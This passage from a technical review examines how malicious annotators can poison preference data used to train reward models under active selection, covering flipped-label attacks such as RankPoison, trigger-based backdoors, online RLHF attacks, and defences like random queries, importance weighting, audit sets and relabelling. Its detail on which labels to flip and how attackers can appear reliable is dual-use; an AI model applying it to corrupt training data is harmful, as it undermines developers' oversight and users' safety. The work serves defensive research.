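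In a study of uncertainty sampling, Uy reduced chance differences between the two selection rules by deciding before each run which labels in the pool would be wrong. Both rules therefore got the same answer if they queried the same item. A preference experiment could fix every honest annotator's answers in the same way.

Uy also added a control that separates exposure (how many wrong labels are collected) from influence (how much each one harms accuracy). Uncertainty sampling collects more wrong labels when errors are concentrated on difficult items, so Uy compared those runs with runs in which errors were random but about as common among the labels collected. If errors on difficult items were more harmful in themselves, they would reduce accuracy more than random errors do. Uy found no reliable sign of this on any of three datasets. On one of them, accuracy was 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points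 higher with errors on difficult items than with random errors at two of the noise rates.

Measuring persistence requires a different control. Developers can first run the selector without an attack and save its queries, then train on those queries with the malicious labels added. In this replay, false labels can change the model without affecting which queries are selected. If a live attack does more harm than the replay, the extra harm comes from misdirected queries. The features-only version of D-optimal design, which Zhao and Jun tested, can serve as a second check because false labels cannot affect which queries it selects.

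### How many labels?

Developers use active selection to buy fewer labels, so they need to compare datasets that give equal accuracy without an attack, as well as datasets of equal size. If 500 actively selected labels are as good as 1,000 random ones, the attackers in the earlier example supply 17.5 malicious labels under active selection and 7.5 under random selection. The exposure ratio is then 2.3, down from 4.7 at equal size. But an attacker with a fixed number of fake labels benefits from the smaller dataset, because those labels make up a larger share of it.

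Testing only one dataset size can also mislead, because the ranking of selection rules changes as labels accumulate. On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhao and Jun found that D-optimal design did well early but improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started behind and eventually almost matched their own method. In Uy's breast cancer data, the advantage of uncertainty sampling over random selection peaked at 2.5 percentage points with 35 labels and was 0.3 points with 400. An experiment should therefore report accuracy and harm throughout training.

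### An attacker who adapts

Yang, Xu and Lai prepare one attacked dataset before training and give it to every defence, which is a fair way to compare defences against that attack. The same method doesn't work for comparing selection rules, because each rule sends different pairs to the annotators, so the attacker has to plan again for each one.

Label flips planned for one model may also be a poor choice for another. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) ranked 42,537 preference pairs by their estimated influence on each of three language models. Of the top 0.5 per cent of pairs for each model, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22 per cent, while Llama 2 7B shared almost none with either.

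The best method of attack also varies by task. Wu and colleagues compared a gradient-based search with a simple rule that flips labels on the pairs most similar to the attacker's target, and each did better on some tasks. A fair experiment would try several attacks under every selection rule, with the same attacker knowledge and computing time, and compare the most harmful result under each rule. An attacker who runs annotation accounts should see only the pairs the platform assigns to those accounts.

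A badly planned attack can make a selection rule look robust. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a method that takes a poisoned dataset and finds another that produces the same reward model with fewer flipped labels. The harm per malicious label therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the selection rule.

Random errors are an even worse substitute for an attacker. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a test in which flipped labels favoured shorter responses. At flip rates of 20 per cent or more, a training method designed to tolerate noise did worse than ordinary DPO.

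### How many runs?

The amplification factor compares two differences, so it combines the errors in four measured accuracies. If each accuracy varies between independent runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the difference in harm has a standard error of 4/√n points, where n is the number of runs per condition. That is 1.8 points with five runs and 0.4 with 100. Using the same random choices in matched runs usually reduces the error.

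The ratio is especially unreliable when malicious labels do almost no harm under random selection. If that harm is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.4, the factor could take almost any value, and the difference in harm is more informative. A ratio of success rates also fails when the attack nearly always works, because neither rate can exceed 100 per cent. Researchers can avoid this by measuring how many malicious labels are needed to produce a fixed amount of harm. If it takes 20 labels under active selection and 60 under random selection, the factor is 3.

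A full set of runs is practical only with small models. Uy's 12,800 trials used logistic regression, and a small reward model on top of a frozen language model would also take fairly little compute to retrain. Developers could then run reinforcement learning for only the most important conditions.

### What to record

Accuracy over all test pairs can hide a narrow attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes an attack on a program that recognises vehicles by their sound. Flipping 48 labels, or 0.5 per cent, made it classify 95.7 per cent of trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent. Trucks made up about 3 per cent of the data, so misclassifying every truck could lower accuracy by at most about 3 points. *SAFER* (2025) shows a similar pattern in reward models. Flipping up to 5 per cent of labels, chosen for their connection to safety, made the models much worse at judging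 safety, while their scores on ordinary chat held up at some flip rates.

An experiment should measure the attacker's target directly. For an attack that promotes long answers, this could be the extra reward the model gives an answer for being 100 words longer at equal quality. The experiment should also measure accuracy on pairs where one answer is clearly better, because mistakes there matter most to users. The test pairs should be a random sample of the pool, labeled by trusted people. If the annotators who labeled the training data also label the test pairs, some test labels will be malicious, and the model's agreement with the attacker will be counted as accuracy.

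The reward model's accuracy may not show how much flipped labels harm the language model trained with it. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, flipped random labels in a safety dataset. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 69.92 to 69.86 per cent, but the share of harmful answers from the language model rose from 7.4 to 13.7 per cent.

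The result can also depend on when the experiment ends. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examines a bias in preference data that grows over repeated rounds of RLHF, even without malicious annotators. The bias spread to almost 100 per cent of responses in the early rounds and weakened later. Once nearly every response showed the bias, most new pairs contained it on both sides, so the model no longer learned to prefer it from their labels. As the bias weakened, quality also improved less. An experiment with only one round would have overestimated how long the bias lasts.

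Defences need the same outcome measures, since the share of false labels they catch is a misleading score. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the lowest possible error for deciding whether a single label is reversed, when half of all labels are reversed and the true margin is known:

1 / (1 + e^|margin|).

This is 50 per cent at a tie and 5 per cent at a margin of 3. A defence will therefore catch fewer false labels when the selector favours near-ties, even if the ones it misses do little harm.

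### How much do chosen flips gain?

No published experiment appears to have compared active and random selection of preference pairs while an attacker falsified labels. The closest tests of selection rules used classifiers. Miller and colleagues found that random selection withstood an attack on uncertainty sampling but produced a less accurate classifier than a mixed strategy did. Studies of preference data have instead compared attackers who carefully choose which labels to flip with attackers who flip labels at random.

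Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a language model write longer answers using a method called RankPoison. It takes the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter response, keeps those with the smallest predicted margins, and flips the labels on those that differ most in length. The model's average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, compared with 74 after random flips. The poisoned model gave longer answers than the original on 73 per cent of prompts, compared with 57 per cent for random flips.

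RankPoison flips near-ties to make the attack harder to notice. Without the requirement for a small predicted margin, the average answer grew to 116 tokens, an increase of 53 instead of 23, and the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 16.7 per cent. Limiting the attack to predicted near-ties therefore weakened it, although part of the reason may be that the remaining pairs differed less in length.

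Pathmanathan and colleagues got their best results by training a model on clean data with DPO, then flipping the labels of the pairs in which it favoured the answer labelled as better by the largest margins. They also added a trigger to the affected prompts, so that a model trained on the altered data would behave harmfully whenever the trigger appeared. With 0.5 per cent of labels flipped, or about 212 pairs, GPT-4 gave Llama 2 7B's answers an average harmfulness score of 3.42 out of 5. Random flips produced a similar score, 3.43, only at 4 per cent.

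That eightfold advantage depends on the trigger, which an ordinary annotator cannot add to a prompt. Without a trigger, flipping 25 per cent of labels, chosen by the same rule, had about the same effect as flipping 50 per cent at random, so choosing which labels to flip only about doubled the harm per label.

Wu and colleagues needed far fewer flips because their attacker wanted to promote specific responses. In their safety test, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels gave a success rate of nearly 100 per cent. In other domains, many attacks came close to that rate by flipping 1 to 10 per cent. These figures show that a few well-chosen labels can have a large effect, but they aren't amplification factors, because the attacker could search a finished dataset for the most useful labels to flip and nobody tested whether an active selector would have sent those pairs to annotators more often.

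### Are false labels on close pairs worse?

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested this more directly in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated robots from preferences and flipped either random labels or the labels on pairs with the smallest predicted margins. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, so lower numbers mean more harm.

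| Robot | 10% flipped: random pairs | 10% flipped: closest pairs | 30% flipped: random pairs | 30% flipped: closest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 | 918 | 363 | 498 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 | 550 | 473 | 182 |
| Quadruped | 575 | 460 | 313 | 195 |

Flips on close pairs did much more harm than random flips for HalfCheetah but less harm for Walker in most tests. Across all three robots and four flip rates, they did more harm in seven of twelve comparisons. The standard deviations were often above 100, so five runs are too few to settle most of these comparisons.

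The training method filters out labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, but a false label on a predicted tie never does, so some of the extra harm on close pairs may come from false labels that escaped the filter rather than from greater influence. The simulated teacher was also always right before the flip, so every flip reversed a correct answer, whereas many malicious labels on real near-ties would change nothing.

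### Mistakes and attacks in online learning

Lee and colleagues compared query rules in an online setting where a simulated four-legged robot kept producing new behaviour for teachers to judge. One of their teachers gave the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Over ten runs per rule, the two uncertainty-based rules did best, even though their queries produced more ties. Rules that spread queries across varied behaviours were no better than random selection. These results are mildly reassuring about accidental errors, but the teacher was equally likely to make a mistake on any pair, so no rule could raise the share of wrong labels. The mistakes also did not push the model towards any particular goal.

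In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues tested an attack on an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible reward functions and asks for comparisons only when those functions disagree about a behaviour. The attacker intercepts the answers. It leaves them unchanged when the behaviour follows the attacker's target policy, and otherwise replaces them with answers that make the behaviour look worthless.

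On an 11 by 11 grid where moving right was best, the attack taught the program to move down. The number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of behaviours the program tried, because the attacker rarely had to interfere once the program mostly followed the attacker's target policy. This is a clear example of damage that persists because of what the program does next, but the attacker could alter every answer, which is far more power than a few malicious annotators would have.

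The same study tested a defence that collects many comparisons of each behaviour and adjusts the average for possible tampering. With this defence, the program took the best action 97.72 per cent of the time, the same as without an attack. But the attacker was extremely weak. With the published settings, the formulas require about eight trillion comparisons per behaviour and let the attacker change fewer than one in a million. The study also did not test a version of the algorithm that chose questions at random, so it cannot show whether choosing its own questions made the algorithm easier to attack.

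## Does choosing some queries at random help?

Developers can fill part of each batch with actively selected queries and the rest with random ones. The random queries reduce the share of pairs of the kind the selector favours and make the selector's choices harder for an attacker to predict. They also keep testing the model in areas where it is already confident, including any where false labels caused that confidence.

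### A fixed share of random queries

In the earlier exposure example, near-ties made up 15 per cent of the pool and 70 per cent of the actively selected pairs. If developers draw 30 per cent of their queries uniformly from the pool, near-ties make up

0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 15 = 53.5 per cent

of the total. Attackers who lie only about near-ties then supply about 13 malicious labels in 500 instead of 17.5, and the exposure ratio falls from 4.7 to 3.6. Halving the ratio would take a random share of about 64 per cent. Attackers who lie only about clearer pairs gain from the change, because their malicious labels rise from 7.5 to about 12.

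Choosing some queries at random protects less against planted items that score near the top of the ranking. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zhi and colleagues, planted images made up 0.5 per cent of the pool, and each batch took 1 per cent of the pool. If 30 per cent of each batch had been chosen at random, the entropy rule would still have chosen 0.7 per cent of the pool in the first round, enough to include every planted image.

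Random queries help more when the model is wrongly confident about a type of prompt and the selector therefore never chooses it. Suppose such prompts make up 5 per cent of the pool. If 150 of 500 queries are random, seven or eight of them will be about such prompts on average, and the chance of missing the type entirely is about 1 in 2,000. For a type that makes up 1 per cent of the pool, the chance is 22 per cent. In online DPO, some of the random pairs should come from the original model, because the current policy may no longer produce the responses that would expose the error.

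Choosing some queries at random may reduce accuracy only slightly. Oh and colleagues found that APL did worse than random selection on the same budget when GPT-5-mini judged the answers of one small model. But APL selects for large margins, so this doesn't show how much random queries would reduce accuracy with a selector that chooses near-ties. On image data, *Balancing Uncertainty and Diversity of Samples* (2026) reports good results from an even split between the items a classifier is least and most sure about.

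### The 2017 experiment

Miller, Hu and colleagues tested mixed selection against an attacker who plants items near the classifier's boundary. Their linear classifier started with ten labels and retrained after each new label. In one test it separated two overlapping clusters of points on a plane, and in the other it distinguished handwritten 5s from 6s using 784 pixels. Each pool held 190 unlabelled items, and they averaged the results over ten trials.

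The attacker knows the pool, the labelled data and the current boundary. Before each query, the attacker projects every item onto the boundary, where the classifier is least certain, and adds the least useful of the resulting candidates to the pool. Some of the planted digits looked like a 5 on top of a 6. The labels were always correct, unlike in the 2014 attack by Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, which seemed to depend on wrong labels near the boundary.

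Maximum expected utility, one of the rules tested, picks the item whose label should most increase the probability that the classifier gives to the right answers. For unlabeled items, it treats the classifier's current predictions as the right answers. The mixtures used this rule with probability p and uncertainty sampling otherwise.

| Rule | With the attack | Without the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Lost accuracy over the first 15 queries on the plane, and did worst on digits | Best on digits |
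| Maximum expected utility | Improved fastest at first, then settled on a poorer boundary | Settled on a poorer boundary |
| Mixtures | Improved steadily as p rose from 0.25 to 0.75 | Almost the same for every p |
| Random selection | Robust, but ended less accurate than the mixtures on the plane | Did poorly on digits |

Uncertainty sampling picked the planted item every time. For points in the plane, this only delayed learning, because correctly labelled items on the boundary became useful once the boundary was nearly right. The delay was much longer for digits. Maximum expected utility resisted the attack but drew many items from one class, which explains its poorer final boundary. In the mixtures, uncertainty sampling corrected some of that imbalance.

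At p = 0.75, uncertainty sampling chooses only a quarter of the queries, so planted items can take up about a quarter of the labels instead of all. However, the attacker chose items with the lowest expected utility, so a rule that selects the highest was almost certain to pass over them. An attacker who knew about the mixture could have planted items that both rules would tend to select. The mixtures also didn't choose queries uniformly at random, so they are only indirect evidence that choosing some queries at random helps. Miller, Hu and colleagues expected false labels to make the damage last but did not test any.

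### Sampling in proportion to a score

Instead of splitting the budget, a selector can give every pair some chance of selection and give high-scoring pairs a better one. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, compare three ways to turn a score s, or a rank r, into a probability:

- softmax, proportional to e^(βs)
- power, proportional to s^β
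- soft-rank, proportional to r^(−β)

At β = 0 every pair is equally likely to be chosen, and as β grows the rule gets closer to choosing the highest-scoring pairs. Kirsch and colleagues wanted to avoid redundant batches. Their rules matched or beat top-score selection on several image datasets and took about the same time to run. They did not test the rules against an attacker.

The protection from the power rule depends on β. Suppose near-ties make up 15 per cent of a pool and have an entropy score of 0.98, while every other pair scores 0.70. Near-ties then make up about 20 per cent of queries at β = 1 and 84 per cent at β = 10. At β = 1, a planted tie with the maximum score of 1 is only 1.35 times as likely to reach an annotator as under random selection. Choosing a fixed share of queries at random doesn't limit a planted tie's advantage in this way, because the remaining queries still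 go to the top-ranked pairs.

Chatbot Arena has used proportional sampling on a live site. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site favours pairs of models for which one more vote would most narrow the confidence interval. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, tested a version with the score

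√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)),

where v is the variance of the pair's votes and n is their number. A pair with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up as one with 100 votes and the same variance. An even split makes a pair only 2.3 times as likely to come up as a 95-to-5 split does, so this rule barely favours near-ties.

### Importance weighting

Importance-weighted active learning, which Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced, corrects for sampling bias by recording how likely each query was. For each pair in a stream, the program calculates a probability p and asks for the label with that probability. If it gets the label, it gives it a weight of 1/p. The estimated loss of a model h after T pairs is

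L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Q/p) × loss of h on the pair,

where Q is 1 if the program asked for the label and 0 if it did not. Q is 1 with probability p, so Q/p averages 1 and the estimate equals, on average, the loss from labelling the whole stream, as long as p is never zero.

In one version, Beygelzimer and colleagues set a minimum probability of 0.1 for requesting an item's label and raised it when ten decision trees disagreed about the item. On five standard datasets, the program requested between 40 and 82 per cent of the labels. Compared with a learner given every label, its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower to 0.8 points higher.

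However, a false label gets the same weight as an honest one, so at p = 0.05 it counts 20 times. Suppose a stream contains 10,000 pairs, and the program always queries 1,000 of them and queries each of the others with a probability of 0.05. It collects about 1,450 labels, including 450 that count 20 times each. Attackers who run 5 per cent of the accounts and always lie supply about 50 false labels in the first group and 22.5 in the second. Together these have a weight of 50 + 450 = 500, or 5 per cent of the total, the same share as if the developers had collected labels for every pair.

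Weighting therefore cancels the change in exposure, on average, when attackers follow the same rule on every pair they see. But weighting helps an attacker who can give only a few false labels and chooses which pairs to mislabel. Twenty false labels have a total weight of 20 on frequently queried pairs and 400 on rarely queried ones. Rarely queried pairs often have an obvious winner, so the attacker can guess which they are, but false labels on them are also easier to spot.

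Another version of the algorithm avoids this problem. It sets p to the largest difference in loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between any two remaining hypotheses. If p is 0.05, those hypotheses differ by at most 0.05 on that label, so after weighting, the label can favour one over another by at most 1, the same limit as for a label with p = 1. But this version uses hard elimination, so it is vulnerable to early lies. CALruption instead uses a robust average to limit the effect of heavily weighted errors.

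Predictions from an AI judge don't solve the problem either. Sargent and colleagues use them to reduce the noise from large weights by applying each weight only to the difference between the human label and a multiple of the judge's prediction. But reversing the human label still changes that difference by as much as it changes the label itself, whatever the judge predicted.

Leaving out the weights has a drawback too, because it can make confidence intervals less reliable. In a simulation by Sargent and colleagues with 10,000 honest votes, one rule favoured models with similar scores and chose 10 per cent of queries at random. For the difference between models that the 90 per cent confidence intervals missed most often, the interval contained the true value in 50 per cent of trials without weights and 87 per cent with them. The earlier results of Farquhar and colleagues weaken the case for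 weights in neural reward models.

### How small can the random share be?

A higher minimum probability limits the damage from one label but saves fewer labels. With a minimum of 0.3, no label counts more than 3.3 times. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, even without an attacker, a minimum of p can require up to 2/p² times as many labels as ordinary learning in the worst case. This is 200 times as many at 0.1 and 800 times as many at 0.05, although their experiments needed far fewer.

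Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the data to estimate how wrong the model's predictions are, then pick the mix of uniform and active sampling that should give the least variable result. With enough data and a good estimate of those errors, the mix does at least as well as either method alone. In their survey experiments, the best mix was close to uniform when they had few labels and moved towards active sampling as the error estimates improved. Starting close to uniform also suits a developer worried about false labels, because one label moves the model most in early rounds. But the error estimates come from the labels, so an attacker could distort them too.

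Li, Zrnic and Candès recommend a geometric blend of the uniform and active probabilities, but a linear blend limits the weights better. Suppose a pair has probability 0.1 under uniform sampling and 0.001 under the active rule, and the blend is 30 per cent uniform. The linear blend raises the pair's probability to about 0.031, which gives it a weight of 33. The geometric blend raises it only to about 0.004, which gives it a weight of 250 before the small rescaling that keeps the budget fixed.

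The random share of queries shouldn't shrink to zero. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the chance of querying a pair of models approaches zero, no method can reliably estimate the pair's win rate with the usual accuracy, where error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes. This holds even with an AI judge, as long as human votes on the pair are noisy.

### An audit set

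Developers can also set aside a random sample of pairs and never train on them. This audit set contains the same mix of pairs as the pool, so accuracy on it needs no weighting. If that accuracy falls while the model fits the selected pairs well, the selected queries may be the cause.

Small or narrow damage is easy to miss. With 500 audit pairs and an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so a drop of that size could be due to chance. A brand that appears in 1 per cent of prompts will appear in only about five of the pairs. Developers who suspect a particular target therefore need extra pairs about it.

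Like any test labels, the audit labels have to come from trusted people. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, explain that developers with clean validation data can detect poisoned examples that make a classifier less accurate. Detection is much harder when no time stamp, record of origin or other information identifies any clean data. If the usual annotators label the audit set, attackers among them can hide the damage with false labels. On exact ties, a model that always prefers the longer response agrees with honest annotators 50 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the audit labels come from attackers who always choose the longer response, agreement rises to 52.5 per cent, and the damage looks like a small improvement.

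Random queries can help identify malicious annotators. Chiang and colleagues compare each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models. If 5 of 100 earlier voters chose a particular model, another vote for it gets a p-value of 6/101, or 0.06. If 50 chose it, the p-value is 0.50. Lopsided comparisons are therefore the most revealing, but a selector that favours close pairs would rarely make them.

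### Annotators who lie about every pair

Choosing queries at random cannot reduce the number of malicious labels from annotators who lie about everything. In the earlier exposure example, that number was 25 in 500 under both selection rules. Importance weighting doesn't remove these annotators' influence either, because it estimates the loss on the labels that the whole workforce would give, including the lies.

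Random queries can even make these lies more harmful. In the earlier length example, malicious labels gave longer responses a bonus that was more than three times as large when every pair had a margin of 3 as when every pair was a tie, with the same share of malicious labels in both cases. Replacing near-ties with clearer pairs would therefore increase the bonus, even with the same number of malicious labels.

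## When is it worth labelling a pair more than once?

Asking several people about the same pair might limit the damage from annotators who lie about every pair, because honest annotators can outvote a malicious one. But each extra label uses as much of the labelling budget as a label on a new pair.

### A new pair or another opinion?

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculated how much a majority vote improves accuracy. If each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time. Extra votes make the majority less accurate if each annotator is right less than half the time.

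Making existing labels more accurate does not always produce a better classifier than labelling new examples. Sheng and colleagues compared the two on a dataset of mushrooms. When they started with 100 examples and annotators who were right 60 per cent of the time, relabelling those examples worked better. With 50 examples and annotators who were right 80 per cent of the time, labelling new ones worked better.

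*To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) compared relabelling examples with labelling new ones on 12 datasets, using a fixed budget. When annotators were right only 55 per cent of the time, relabelling helped on five datasets, all with at least 100 features. It also helped more when budgets were small. In simulations with decision trees, single labels overtook repeated ones at a budget of about 4,000 labels when annotators were right 55 per cent of the time, and at about 60,000 when they were right 75 per cent of the time. A flexible model trained on little data fits the labelling errors, which average out in a large dataset. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) proved that it is better to label many examples once if annotators are accurate enough.

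These results don't settle the question for preference data. Reward models have thousands of features and annotators often disagree, which favours repeats, but large budgets favour new pairs. But new pairs are of little use if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting data barely improved the model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The paper estimates that each annotated pair cost $0.10 to $0.70, so a second label for each of 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000.

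### How often one vote decides the majority

Suppose one of k annotators is malicious, k is odd, and each honest annotator prefers the better response with probability p. The malicious vote decides the result only if the others split evenly, which has probability

C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((k − 1)/2),

where C counts the ways to choose which half of the honest annotators vote for the better response.

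| Honest annotators who prefer the better response | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (an exact tie) | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 73% (a margin of 1) | 39% | 23% | 10% |
| 95% (a margin of about 3) | 9.5% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

When the attacker casts the deciding vote, an honest annotator would sometimes have voted the same way. On an exact tie this happens half the time, so the attacker changes 25 per cent of three-vote results, compared with 50 per cent of single labels. On the clearest pairs in the table, the attacker changes 9 per cent of three-vote results and 95 per cent of single labels. Majority voting therefore protects least on near-ties, which entropy sampling tends to favour.

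Majority voting also fails to remove a steady bias. In the earlier length example, 10 per cent of the labels on tied pairs were malicious and the fitted margin was 0.20. If developers train on the majority of three votes, the longer response wins 57.5 per cent of the pairs instead of 55, and the margin rises to 0.30. With nine votes, the margin rises to 0.50, and the developers have paid for nine times as many labels. Majority voting exaggerates honest preferences at least as much, so the larger bonus for length need not overturn more of the clear pairs.

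### Training on the vote share

Developers can keep the split instead of reducing it to a winner. If s is the share of votes for response A and m is the predicted margin in its favour, the loss becomes

−s log σ(m) − (1 − s) log σ(−m).

Here s is a soft label. Reversing one of k votes changes s by 1/k, so it shifts the gradient by βx/k, compared with βx when there is only one vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses vote shares in this way to train reward models. Sheng and colleagues got a similar effect by giving the classifier a weighted copy of each example for every different label the example had received. This did at least as well as majority voting on all 12 of their datasets when annotators were right 60 per cent of the time, but had no advantage when they were right 80 per cent of the time.

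Collecting k votes per pair reduces the influence of a false vote but takes k times as many labels. Five votes on each of 10,000 pairs use as many labels as single labels on 50,000 pairs, which would dilute a false label about as well. If the budget stays at 10,000 labels, five votes per pair cover only 2,000 pairs. The curvature of the loss is then about a fifth as large, which cancels the smaller shift in the gradient, so one false vote moves the weights about as far as a false single label would have. Soft labels also leave the length bonus at 0.20, because the attackers still supply 10 per cent of the votes. Repeated labels have a clearer advantage on an unusual pair, because the pool may contain no similar pairs to dilute a false label.

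Some developers use repeated labels to discard close pairs. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences between images, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and the developers trained only on pairs with more than 95 per cent "inter-annotator confidence". If this means the share of votes, the annotators had to be unanimous, since 18 votes out of 19 is only 94.7 per cent. In that case, one malicious annotator could remove any pair they judged.

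### Which pairs deserve another label?

Sheng and colleagues tested a rule of buying more labels wherever the vote is close, and found that in the long run it produced less accurate labels than giving every item the same number of votes. If annotators are right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, but the rule still treats the item as uncertain and keeps buying labels. It also never rechecks an item on which the first three annotators all made the same mistake. An attacker could exploit the first weakness by dissenting to waste the budget, and the second by having a few colluders agree early.

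Sheng and colleagues did better with a score that combined how likely the majority was to be wrong, given the votes, with how unsure the classifier was. Average accuracy across the 12 datasets was 79.5 per cent with this score and 73.7 per cent with equal numbers of votes.

Uncertainty sampling has a similar problem if it can choose labelled items again. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Re-Active Learning*, found that it often keeps picking the same item. This happens when the classifier is unsure about an item whose existing labels agree. Another label then changes neither the majority nor the classifier, so uncertainty sampling picks the item again. Their alternative, impact sampling, retrains the classifier with each possible label and picks the item that could change the most predictions. If an item already has several matching labels, impact sampling divides the item's impact by the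 number of opposing labels needed to change the majority.

Impact sampling beat uncertainty sampling in simulations where 25 per cent of labels were wrong. Lin, Mausam and Weld found a significant gain with real annotators on a task about sentences, but not on one about images of galaxies. Impact sampling took about 26 seconds to choose each label, even with a simple classifier, so retraining a large reward model for every candidate would be impractical.

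Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, studied how to find the majority view of every item. The number of labels an item needs is proportional to 1/(2q − 1)², where q is the share of careful annotators who favour one answer. This is about 1.2 when q is 95 per cent and 100 when it is 55 per cent. If a tenth of the pairs split 55 to 45 and the rest 95 to 5, then by their formulas an adaptive scheme needs about a ninth as many labels as one that treats all pairs alike, ignoring constants. But about 90 per cent of those labels go to the close pairs, which is a poor use of money for a reward model because misordering close pairs does it little harm. Their algorithm also settles an item permanently once the votes look decisive, so colluders who label a pair early could determine its final label.

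To limit the damage from false labels, developers could instead multiply a label's leverage by the gap between the predicted and reported preference. The gap is 1 minus the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. That probability should come from a model fitted without the pair, because a label with high leverage pulls the prediction towards itself. The table applies this rule to four invented labels.

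| Label | Leverage | Probability the model gave to this choice | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary near-tie | 0.005 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary pair, surprising choice | 0.005 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.0045 |
| Unusual near-tie | 0.1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unusual pair, surprising choice | 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The two near-ties are equally close, but the unusual one scores 20 times as high. A second label on such a pair also reduces the influence of the first. If the first label has a leverage of 0.8, adding a second leaves each with a leverage of 0.44, as long as the predicted margin stays the same. The rule can miss a false label that agrees with an already corrupted model, so some repeats should go to randomly chosen pairs.

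### Who should give the next opinion?

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats choosing the pair and choosing the annotator as one design problem. The most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) explain that someone who never makes mistakes reveals which option is better but not by how much, while occasional mistakes suggest that the gap is small. In their simulations of restaurant recommendations, a program that chose among 21 annotators by the expected value of their answers learned more accurately than one that always asked the most reliable annotator.

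Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the pair and the annotator together using D-optimal design. If α is the annotator's reliability, as in the trust model described earlier, their rule amounts to maximising

α²σ(αm)(1 − σ(αm)) · xᵀH⁻¹x.

For a given pair, a label gives the most information about the margin when αm is about 2.4, where α is the annotator's reliability and m is the predicted margin. A pair with a predicted margin of 3 should therefore go to someone with an α of about 0.8. A near-tie should go to the most reliable person available, because a small m calls for a large α.

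The attacker described earlier can exploit this by answering clear pairs honestly to appear reliable. The program then sends that person the near-ties and gives their answers more weight, because reversing a label shifts the gradient in proportion to α. Yan, Fung and colleagues noted in *Active Learning from Multiple Knowledge Sources* that annotators may be adversarial. But Barnett and colleagues and Liu and colleagues assume that no annotator's α is negative, so their models leave out people who deliberately reverse their answers.

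Assigning annotators at random makes it harder for an attacker to control the majority vote on a chosen pair. With three votes per pair, malicious annotators hold at least two votes on only 0.7 per cent of pairs if they make up 5 per cent of annotators, and on 22 per cent of pairs if they make up 30 per cent. These figures assume that nobody votes twice on a pair or skips pairs, since an attacker who can skip will wait for the useful ones.

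Developers can also limit the weight of any one group. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, split 12 annotators into three groups of four and took a majority vote within each group, then across the groups. If four colluders all fall in one group, they win about 53 per cent of exact ties, compared with 86 per cent if all 12 votes count equally. Colluders may come from the same recruitment channel, so grouping annotators by channel would make this protection more likely to work. The MultiPref dataset already draws on two pools, with two crowd workers and two experts labelling each pair. But *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per pair keep the individual labels, and without these developers cannot recount the votes after identifying an attacker.

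No assignment scheme works if there are too many attackers. If a share a of annotators always votes for the worse response, and a share p of the honest annotators votes for the better one, extra votes help only while (1 − a)p is above one half. Below that, each extra vote makes the wrong result more likely. Attackers need 47 per cent of the workforce to reach this limit when p is 95 per cent, but only 9 per cent when p is 55 per cent. At a margin of 0.1, they need less than 5 per cent.

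### Relabelling when accuracy drops

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) tested relabelling against a simulated malicious labeller. The classifier distinguished photographs of aeroplanes from photographs of frogs. Ten of the 11 simulated labellers made mistakes 5 per cent of the time, and the other deliberately labelled aeroplanes as frogs.

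After each round, the program tests the classifier on a secured test set that attackers cannot see. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, three people relabel the new batch, and the program discards any image they disagree on. If they agree with one another but not with the original label, the program trusts the original labeller less.

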